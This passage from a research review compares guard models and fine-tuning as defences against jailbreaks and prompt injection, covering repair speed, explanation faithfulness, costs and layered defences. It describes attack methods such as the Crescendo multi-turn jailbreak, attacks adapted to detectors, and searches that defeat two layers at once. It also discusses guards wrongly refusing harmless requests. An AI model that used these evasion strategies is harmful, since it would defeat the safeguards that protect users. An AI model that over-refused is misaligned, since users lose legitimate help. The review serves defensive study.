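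In the same experiments, training made a Llama agent worse at harmless tasks in an unfamiliar setting. He and colleagues trained the agents in one simulated environment and tested them in another. With no attack present, the original Llama agent completed 40% of its tasks. After supervised fine-tuning it completed 15% or 16%, depending on the collection, and after reinforcement learning 26% or 30%. Low attack success rates can partly reflect this loss, because an agent that gives up easily is hard to hijack. PIPETTE avoided the loss on Qwen, which completed 62% of its tasks before training and 65% after.

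### Repairing a guard

If a defence will inevitably meet inputs its developers did not foresee, it matters how quickly they can repair it. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposed watching for new jailbreaks and updating a guard model after seeing only a few examples of each. The method generates many variations of those examples and fine-tunes the guard model on them. This greatly reduced the success of both seen and unseen jailbreaks, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests.

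Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, also automated the discovery of new attacks. Their guard, a small model based on GPT-2, measures how far a prompt's activations are from those of its training examples. If the distance is unusually large, the system treats the prompt as a new kind of jailbreak and trains the guard on it with LoRA. Across ten kinds of jailbreak, the guard needed a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, to reach its best performance, while Llama Guard needed four. Encoded prompts and prompts in Zulu took more updates, up to 38.

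Yang and colleagues report that the guard kept an F1 of about 0.85 on ordinary prompts after these LoRA updates, while updating all its weights lowered F1 to 0.80. However, 640 of the 954 ordinary prompts were unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have perfect recall and 67% precision, for an F1 of about 0.80. The fully updated guard may therefore have been flagging everything. The updates used only jailbreaks, with no harmless examples to discourage this. The LoRA guard scored only about 0.05 higher, and the paper should have reported the false positive rate separately.

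Sangfor's system, which Ming and colleagues describe, includes harmless examples in every round. Once staff confirm a new threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The system keeps every example that the current guard misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and some easy ones. It then trains a fresh copy of the base model on these and on everything kept from earlier rounds. The table shows the guard's percentage F1 on each new threat over six rounds.

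| Round and new threat | Before the round | After the round | After round six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| 2. Misinformation about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 3. Misinformation about physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| 4. Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| 5. Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| 6. Requests in mathematical symbols | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

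The guard lost almost no performance on earlier threats. Its average F1 on six general safety benchmarks rose from 85.3 to 86.8, although its score on one of them fell by 4 points in the fourth round before mostly recovering. The false positive rate on harmless role-play requests fell from 67% for the original guard to under 2%.

A round took 16 hours, or 24 if the guard needed an extra stage of reinforcement learning. Staff spent about two of those hours on it, whereas the company's manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours. These times exclude the period before someone notices the threat, which may be the longest delay. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that write its examples are weak in such languages.

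New kinds of harmful input are difficult to notice when they look like ordinary text. In Ming and colleagues' tests, AdaptiveGuard scored only 18.8 on misinformation about territory. The messages looked ordinary, so its check for unusual prompts never triggered an update. Sangfor relies partly on customers and its own security staff to report such gaps.

### Is it the side or the data?

These repairs all concern guards, and none of the three studies timed a repair to a protected model's own weights. Computing time may not be the main obstacle to such a repair, since SecPO's training took less than a day, compared with about six hours for Sangfor's much smaller guard. But a developer who retrains a chatbot or an agent has to check everything else it does, including whether it still finishes ordinary tasks, while a guard's narrow verdict is quick to retest. Updating a store of known cases can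 be faster than retraining either kind of model, since GuardrailAgent adds a missed jailbreak without any training. The study of delayed-trigger injections offers the closest comparison of repairs, and there retraining helped two detectors far more than it helped Meta-SecAlign.

Whether a defence acts on the input or the weights therefore affects how quickly it recovers, but the training data seem to matter more for whether it fails. Detectors learned which datasets their harmless examples came from, and fine-tuned models learned where in a prompt the attacks usually appeared. These patterns held in the training examples but not elsewhere. Adding data helps only if it covers what was missing, as Shire and Kim's 419 extra prompts showed. A firmer answer would require training a guard and a protected model on the same examples and testing both on the same unfamiliar inputs, which none of these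 studies did.

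## Can people see why a defence acted as it did?

A detector might flag an email because it contains a planted instruction, or only because its formatting resembles a known collection of attacks. The verdict looks the same either way, which is why the dataset shortcuts that Fomin found had gone unnoticed.

People may want to know what a defence changed or blocked, why it did so, and what it will do next time. A log can record that a guard blocked a question about how to "kill" a computer process, but not whether the word "kill" was the cause. Even someone who knows the word was the cause may be unable to predict whether the guard would block a question about how to "terminate" a process. Input-side interventions make it easy to see what happened but harder to see why, because a guard's written explanation may not match what caused the verdict. Some of the best evidence about causes comes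 from experiments on activations.

### What the records show

An operator can store a prompt before and after paraphrasing, along with any warning added to it and any cases fetched for comparison. From these records, the operator can sometimes spot a mistake immediately, such as the mislabelled trip-planning template that caused GuardrailAgent's false alarm about Rome.

However, a record of a guard's inputs does not show how the guard used them. Class-RAG, for example, still caught most unsafe prompts when its library contained false labels, so it was not relying on the retrieved cases alone. An operator using a commercial filter may see even less. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) notes that services such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails often lack transparency.

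Fine-tuning leaves no record for each request. A developer can subtract the old weights from the new ones to see what changed, but the result is billions of numbers, not a rule. The training examples are readable, but they don't fully determine what the model learns. For example, models trained with SecAlign can skip a user's second question, although nobody wrote a rule telling them to.

### Do guards give their real reasons?

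An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. *GuardReasoner* (2025) presents its guard as explainable because the guard writes out its reasoning before its verdict, but writing the reasoning first does not prove that it determined the verdict.

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) had a reasoning guard write its reasoning several times for each input and took the majority verdict. The verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. Na also trained a linear probe on the guard's activations at the point where it gives its verdict, then applied the probe to activations from early in the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 at both points. In a separate comparison, a small Llama model had an F1 score of 81.4 whether it was trained to give only a verdict or to reason first.

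Na concludes that the reasoning largely justifies a decision the guard has already made. The evidence supports this but isn't conclusive. Even if the reasoning determines the verdict, the verdict should stay the same when the guard makes the same argument each time. A stronger test would replace the reasoning with an argument for the opposite verdict. The probe's confidence of 0.67 is also modest for a decision that is supposedly already made.

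A guard's verdict sometimes contradicts its stated reasoning. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe guards whose reasoning identifies a harmful aim but which pass the text anyway, and guards whose reasoning concludes that a text is acceptable but which block it. They score separately whether the reasoning applies the written safety policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. A guard could misapply the policy and still reach a verdict that follows from its reasoning.

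ConsisGuard trains on examples that score well on both properties. This reduced both kinds of disagreement, but consistency and accuracy did not always improve together. On harmful-prompt benchmarks, a version trained with DPO scored higher than ConsisGuard on consistency (9.65 against 9.36) but lower on F1 (80.7 against 81.6). Such training could also teach a guard to write explanations that fit verdicts it reaches by other means. To address this risk, Wang and colleagues also train the activations behind the reasoning and the verdict to keep the relationship they have in consistent examples.

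### Testing the words a guard cites

The guard in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) highlights words in the prompt to explain its verdict, which can be easier to check than a longer explanation. To create training examples, Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini two leading questions about each prompt, one assuming the prompt was safe and the other assuming it was unsafe. They kept the words GPT-4o-mini cited only if it rejected the false assumption. The guard therefore learns to highlight the words another model cited, which may not be the ones that led to its own verdict.

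*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) tests whether the phrases a guard cites for its verdict affect that verdict. The guard, ARBITER, writes a case that the prompt is safe and a case that it is unsafe, compares them, and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", it also cites phrases in the prompt as the reason. When the researchers deleted those phrases and ran the guard again, the average probability of "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data.

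The cited phrases clearly affect the verdict, but the test is limited. Deleting the dangerous part of a request can make it harmless, so any competent guard should then change its verdict, whichever phrases it had cited. Islam and colleagues did not compare the results with deleting other words. They also tested only prompts that ARBITER had correctly called unsafe, so the results don't cover false alarms, which are the cases a user would appeal. For prompts it labels safe, ARBITER always gives the explanation "safe prompt", which doesn't help anyone investigate a missed attack.

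ARBITER's longer reasoning was less reliable than one might expect from its list of phrases. Two reviewers checked 200 examples and found that the comparison agreed with the final verdict in only about 85% of them.

The choice of test can also change which explanation looks more faithful. Comprehensiveness measures how far the guard's score falls when someone deletes the cited words. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when someone keeps only those words, so a smaller drop is better. Suppose a guard gives a prompt a score of 0.99, and two explanations cite different words:

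| Explanation | Score without the cited words | Comprehensiveness | Score with only the cited words | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

One explanation can score better on comprehensiveness and another on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses such reversals. They make a claim that an explanation is "faithful" hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

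Explanations can still be useful if they help people predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they do, though for general-purpose models rather than guards. It also describes how explanations can mislead, either by citing something that did not affect the decision or by omitting something that did. In a moral dilemma, for example, GPT-5.2 explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving, but its choice in a related case contradicted this. The hiring models that left race out of their explanations made the second error.

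### What activations can explain

Representation editing tests cause more directly, because an engineer can add or remove a direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) summarises work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models. They also found that GCG's attack strings work by suppressing this direction. An engineer can therefore test an explanation of a successful jailbreak by changing the activations, without relying on the model's own account.

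Reading activations can also help explain a defence's failures, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found with circuit breakers. They studied Crescendo, a jailbreak that starts with innocent questions and builds on the model's answers. One conversation began with Finland's defences in the Winter War, moved on to homemade weapons, and ended with how the Finns made Molotov cocktails. Crescendo succeeded 54% of the time against the circuit-breaker model, only 10 percentage points less than against the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

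To find out why, the researchers trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless answers in single exchanges. The probes were more than 99% accurate on new examples of this kind. The researchers then varied how much of the earlier conversation the model read before the final answers from five successful Crescendo attacks. The probes generally classified fewer of an answer's tokens as harmful when the model had read more of the conversation, even though the answer was unchanged. The share of tokens classified as harmful rose sharply when the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the harmful material.

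Circuit breakers may miss harm that builds up gradually because they disrupt activations like those in their harmful training examples, and the earlier conversation makes a harmful answer's activations look harmless. In some cases, preventing the model from using its own earlier replies made the final answer look more harmful, so those replies had helped make it look harmless. Combining the whole conversation into one user message made almost no difference.

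The explanation is plausible but tentative. It rests on five conversations and one kind of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have detected some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations. They did not push the activations back towards the harmful region to test whether the circuit breakers would then work.

A readable concept can also give attackers a clear target. The JBShield detector looks for activations associated with named concepts, including toxicity. Derya and Sunar found that monitoring such concepts at single layers is not robust against attackers who know how the detector works. Their replacement measures how closely activations align with the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens. It flags a prompt if these 15 numbers are far from the usual pattern for both harmless and plainly harmful requests.

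On Llama-3-8B, the only model tested, the new detector had an AUC of 0.99 against the attack that had defeated JBShield. The strongest attack adapted to the new detector succeeded 7% of the time and needed about 13 times as many search steps. However, the detector caught only 58% of fluent jailbreaks generated by PAIR. Its decisions are also harder to explain to a user, since "an unusual pattern across three layers" is a less meaningful reason than "toxic content".

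### Removing dataset shortcuts from an explanation

Fomin's method for explaining a detector's verdict uses retention, the measure of how much of a feature's weight survives when the developer leaves out a training dataset. The usual way to rank features is to multiply z, how strongly the feature is active in the prompt, by w, its weight in the detector. Fomin also multiplies by retention, r:

influence = z · w · r.

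Suppose a detector flags an email, and three features contributed to its score:

| Feature | z | w | z · w | r | z · w · r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting typical of one attack dataset | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 1.14 |
| Request to send data to an outsider | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The formatting feature ranks first in the ordinary calculation but last after weighting by retention, because it mainly identifies a dataset.

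In a test on 1,000 prompts, this weighting changed which features were in the top 20 for 98.1% of the prompts. Features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for those that replaced them. That difference largely follows from the formula, and Fomin did not test whether people found the new explanations more useful.

The weighting can also make an explanation less faithful, because it changes the ranking but not the detector. In the example, the formatting still contributed most to the verdict. An engineer looking for faults should see z · w and r separately, because a high score with low retention is a warning sign.

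Using readable features may also make a detector less accurate. When Fomin held out whole datasets, a detector built on these features had an AUC of 0.838 on Llama, compared with 0.912 for one using raw activations. On Gemma, however, the detector with readable features was more accurate.

### What an auditor, a user and an engineer need

To check whether decisions followed the stated policy, an auditor needs the original input, the verdict, the rule applied and the version of the defence in use. Input-side systems can log all of this for each request, which makes them easier to audit. A guard's rationale for its verdict helps an auditor find cases to question, even if it is not the real cause, but the auditor should also change the details it cites and run the guard again to see whether the verdict changes. With a fine-tuned model, an auditor can examine the training data and test results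 but usually has no rule to connect to a particular refusal.

A user appealing a decision needs a specific reason to dispute and someone who can correct the mistake. Highlighted words or a matching case would let the user explain that "kill" referred to a computer process. The operator could then allow the request or correct a bad entry in the store. A fine-tuned model can also write a reason for refusing, but that reason may be no more faithful than a guard's, and correcting the fault may require more training. Input-side systems are therefore better for appeals, provided the operator shares the information. Operators have a reason to limit what users see, because attackers could use the same information to work out what to change in a blocked prompt.

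An engineer needs to find the cause of a failure and predict whether a repair will work on new inputs. If the engineer has access to the model's internals, representation methods are the most useful for finding causes, because they suggest explanations that experiments can test. Without that access, an input-side guard is easier to investigate than a fine-tuned model, because the engineer can edit the input and run the guard separately. Neither input-side nor weight-side defences let the engineer predict whether a repair will work without testing it on unfamiliar data. The probes in the Crescendo study were almost perfect on single exchanges, but that accuracy did not predict how much their output for the same answer would change after a long conversation.

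## What does each side cost, and what is gained by using both?

Fine-tuning uses most of its computing time before a model is released, while a guard uses some on every request. A company that has a model's weights can use either or both, but a customer who rents the model can usually decide only how much to add to the provider's protections.

### Computing time

Suppose a training run takes T GPU-hours, and a guard would add a share g to the computing time that the service uses. After S GPU-hours of service, the guard has used gS, so the two cost the same when

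S = T / g.

SecPO's training run took 288 GPU-hours. A guard that adds 5% to serving compute would use that much after 288 / 0.05 = 5,760 GPU-hours of service, which 16 GPUs running continuously would reach in 15 days. If the guard added only 1%, about what Anthropic estimates for its newest classifiers, it would take 28,800 GPU-hours of service. Training a second model on SecPO's saved attacks took only 56 GPU-hours, which a 5% guard would use after 1,120 GPU-hours of service.

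The 288 GPU-hours exclude retraining for each new model and running the outside models that Chen and colleagues used to write and score up to 4.6 million injections, or 240 for each of 19,157 training examples. The calculation also leaves out training the guard. The formula treats the two defences as equally good, so it is useful only for choosing between defences that have done about equally well in the same tests.

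Customers pay for the extra text, among other costs. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest Claude models cost $8 per million input tokens. At that price, the 28-token version of the safety reports in Safety Context Injection would add $224 per million requests, and the 300-token version would add $2,400, not counting the cost of running the guard that writes them.

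The delay that guards add varies even more, from 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard to seven seconds for o3. Fine-tuning adds delay only if it makes the model's answers longer.

### Repairs and lost ability

In July 2026, Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak technique had led to US export controls. A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The weights stayed the same, according to the software blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). But users complained that the model had become less capable, because the classifier was passing some of the hardest tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8.

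A guard can make a model less useful without changing its weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter cybersecurity safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. paddo attributes the gap to safeguards that reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Weight-side training can also lower scores, as activation consistency training did, or leave them almost unchanged, as SecPO did.

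The outer layer has the advantage that a provider can vary it by customer. Anthropic offers Mythos to organisations it has approved for cybersecurity or biomedical research, and Fable to everyone else. To do the same with trained refusals, it would need to maintain two sets of weights.

A system prompt is the easiest intervention to add. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic compares the model with and without the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer service. With the prompt, the share of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm that the model handled appropriately throughout rose from 60% to 94%. In a separate test of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, refusals rose from 0% to 0.34%. Customers who build on the model directly don't get this prompt, and Anthropic encourages them to write a comparable one. The simulated users were not trying to defeat the system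 prompt, so the results are weak evidence of how well it works against attackers.

How a defence handles flagged input also affects how useful the system remains. In *The Model Knows Better* (2026), which tested teams of medical agents, the agents gave no answer for a patient's record if the detector in use flagged it. This was true of two detectors. The paper's own defence deletes only the injected sentences, so the agents can still answer. It cut attack success to between 4% and 7% and changed accuracy on clean records by less than one percentage point. Meta-SecAlign, the weight-side defence in the comparison, barely reduced attack success and lowered accuracy on clean records.

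### False alarms and staff time

Suppose a million requests include 100 attacks. A guard that detects 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests. The share of its flags that are right is

90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%.

If a staff member needs three minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes about 55 hours, 50 of them spent on harmless requests. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of eleven, to about 0.009%.

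Better detection would hardly help, because even if a guard caught all 100 attacks, only 9% of the requests it flagged would be attacks. An operator who cannot afford to check flagged requests has to let the guard block them automatically, and it will then wrongly block roughly 1,000 users.

### Do two layers multiply their protection?

If a guard misses 10% of attacks and the model behind it obeys 10%, the two together would fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, provided their failures are independent. In general,

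P(both fail) = P(guard misses) × P(model obeys, given that the guard missed).

If the attacks that get past the guard are also the ones most likely to succeed against the model, more than 10% of them will succeed. If 50% do, the combined failure rate would be 5%.

An attacker who optimises against both layers can do much better than either figure suggests. The calculation assumes that attacks arrive at random from a fixed collection, but an attacker can search for one text that defeats both layers and then reuse it. The search is easiest when the attacker can tell which layer stopped each attempt. Beating both layers with random attempts would take 100 tries on average. If the attacker instead spends about ten tries finding a disguise that passes the guard, then about ten more varying the instruction inside it until the model obeys, the total is about 20. Real disguises and instructions are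 harder to separate, but when Nasr and colleagues added detectors to Meta-SecAlign, a search that scored attacks against both still defeated the detectors.

Adding a second detector can also raise or lower the number of false alarms, depending on how the operator combines the verdicts. The table continues the example of 100 attacks in a million requests, now with two detectors that have the rates given above and make independent errors.

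| Rule | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Flag if either detector does | 99 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Flag only if both do | 81 | 1 | 99% |

The last row shows a better result than we can expect in practice, because detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag a harmless question about computer security.

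### Four defences for a team of agents

Layers can also help by covering different attacks. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested this on six agents that analyse financial documents together. One agent coordinates the work, and the others retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. An injection that hijacks one agent can spread to the others through that agent's messages.

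Paul and Nandy wrote 50 attacks for each of 14 routes into the system, such as a poisoned document or a forged message between agents. They then added four defences, none of which changes the weights of the six agents:

- Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to every message between agents.
- Sanitisation checks the format and length of each message and runs a small classifier that looks for instructions.
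- Permission limits give each agent only the tools that its role requires.
- Anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns, such as a message to an unexpected recipient.

The table shows attack success rates by type of route. The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that the defences fail independently, so that each stops the same share of attacks whether or not the others are present.

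| Route | System prompts only | Signing | Sanitisation | Permission limits | Anomaly detection | All four | All four, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| Tool outputs | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Manipulating the coordinator | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 1.3% |

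Paul and Nandy report that the defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, although the rates in their table average about 3.2%. On each attack route, most of the reduction comes from one defence. Signing does nothing against a poisoned document, and sanitisation does nothing against attacks passed between agents, so an operator who chose only one defence would leave at least two routes open.

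The combined results are close to what would be expected if the defences worked independently, differing by about two to four attacks per row. However, the attacks were fixed. Paul and Nandy refined them against agents with only a system prompt, not against the four defences, and acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better. The models were from 2024. Signing also had a surprisingly large effect, given that an agent that has already obeyed an injection could presumably still sign its own messages.

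The defences added 15 milliseconds per message, which lengthened a 4.8-second task with 15 messages by 225 milliseconds, or 4.7%. The sanitiser's false positive rate was 2.3%. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, about 30% of 15-message tasks would have at least one false alarm.

### The same model with and without safeguards

Developers get the most direct evidence of what an outer layer adds by attacking the same model with and without it. Anthropic does this for prompt injection in three settings in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. For coding and for operating a computer's graphical interface, the added layer is a set of probes that check tool results before the model acts on them. For web browsing, a second classifier also blocks dangerous actions. The attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and ten in web browsing.

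The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, first without the safeguards and then with them. Brackets show the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All four models used extended thinking.

| Model | Coding (40 scenarios) | Computer use (14 scenarios) | Browsing (129 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% (23 → 15) | 7.14% → 5.11% (7 → 8) | 31.5% → 0.08% (81 → 1) |
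| Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% (8 → 11) | 0.82% → 0.46% (4 → 3) | 29.7% → 0% (71 → 0) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% (7 → 5) | 2.25% → 1.46% (4 → 4) | 0.93% → 0% (9 → 0) |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% (13 → 4) | 0.54% → 0.25% (1 → 1) | 3.70% → 0% (11 → 0) |

In coding, the probes stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against three of the models, but hardly any against Mythos 5. In computer use, they lowered the share of successful attempts but did little to reduce the number of scenarios an attacker could eventually break. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, shows the same weakness. VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's February 2026 card that an attacker given 200 attempts in a graphical interface broke through 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

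The browsing results are far better, but they come from the probes and the action classifier together, so they do not measure an input-side defence alone. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the two layers independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. But an injection that poses as a routine step in the user's task might look harmless to the probes and also lead to an action that looks routine to the classifier, so the layers' failures may not be independent. Anthropic does not say whether the people who wrote the browsing attacks could practise against the safeguards. Even for attacks written without such practice, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%.

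The table also allows a rough comparison between adding safeguards and replacing the model. In coding, replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 cut the success rate from 7.03% to 0.56%, while adding probes to Opus 4.8 cut it to 2.09%. In browsing, replacing the model cut the rate from 31.5% to 3.70%, while adding safeguards to Opus 4.8 cut it to 0.08%. The two models differ in more than their safety training, so the reductions from replacing the model don't cleanly measure the effect of a weight-side defence. In both settings, Opus 5 with safeguards did at least as well as either change alone.

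Comparable figures from other developers are scarce, apart from Google's test of a warning added to fine-tuned Gemini 2.5. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection in a single section, on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services. Anthropic tested rival models through public services that may include added safeguards, so its results cannot separate the effect of those safeguards from that of the models' own training.

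Layers can also interfere with each other. When a classifier hands a suspicious request to an older model, the user also gets that model's weaknesses. paddo reports that every successful attack in one set of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Anthropic found that Opus 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 did slightly worse on some measures of alignment than Opus 5 alone, but still considers the combination safer because the older model is less capable of causing harm.

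### Limiting what an agent may do

Permission limits do not depend on the guard or the model recognising an attack, because software outside the model enforces them. If an email assistant has no tool for sending mail, a planted instruction to forward the ten latest messages cannot succeed, however well the attacker words it.

CaMeL, a more elaborate design, derives the agent's plan from the user's request and tracks where each piece of data came from, so software can block sensitive actions that use untrusted data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested it on teams of agents, with 949 injected tasks per model. Protecting each agent separately cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks worked because data lost its record of origin when one agent passed it to another, and extending the tracking across agents stopped them all.

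Permission limits block some actions the user wants. An assistant that cannot send mail, for example, cannot reply to an invoice. The limits also don't stop an agent from misusing the tools it does have. A compliance agent must be able to approve requests, so it can still obey an injected instruction to approve all of them. In Paul and Nandy's tests, permission limits stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but attacks through tool outputs still succeeded 34% of the time with no other defence.

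There is still a strong case for limiting irreversible actions even when a model has resisted many attacks. The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that training has made injections much harder, but still advises against deploying a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. He was commenting on a test in which about 6,000 attempts had failed. If those attempts were independent, the success rate for attacks of that kind would be below about 0.05%, but a more skilled attacker might still succeed with a different method.
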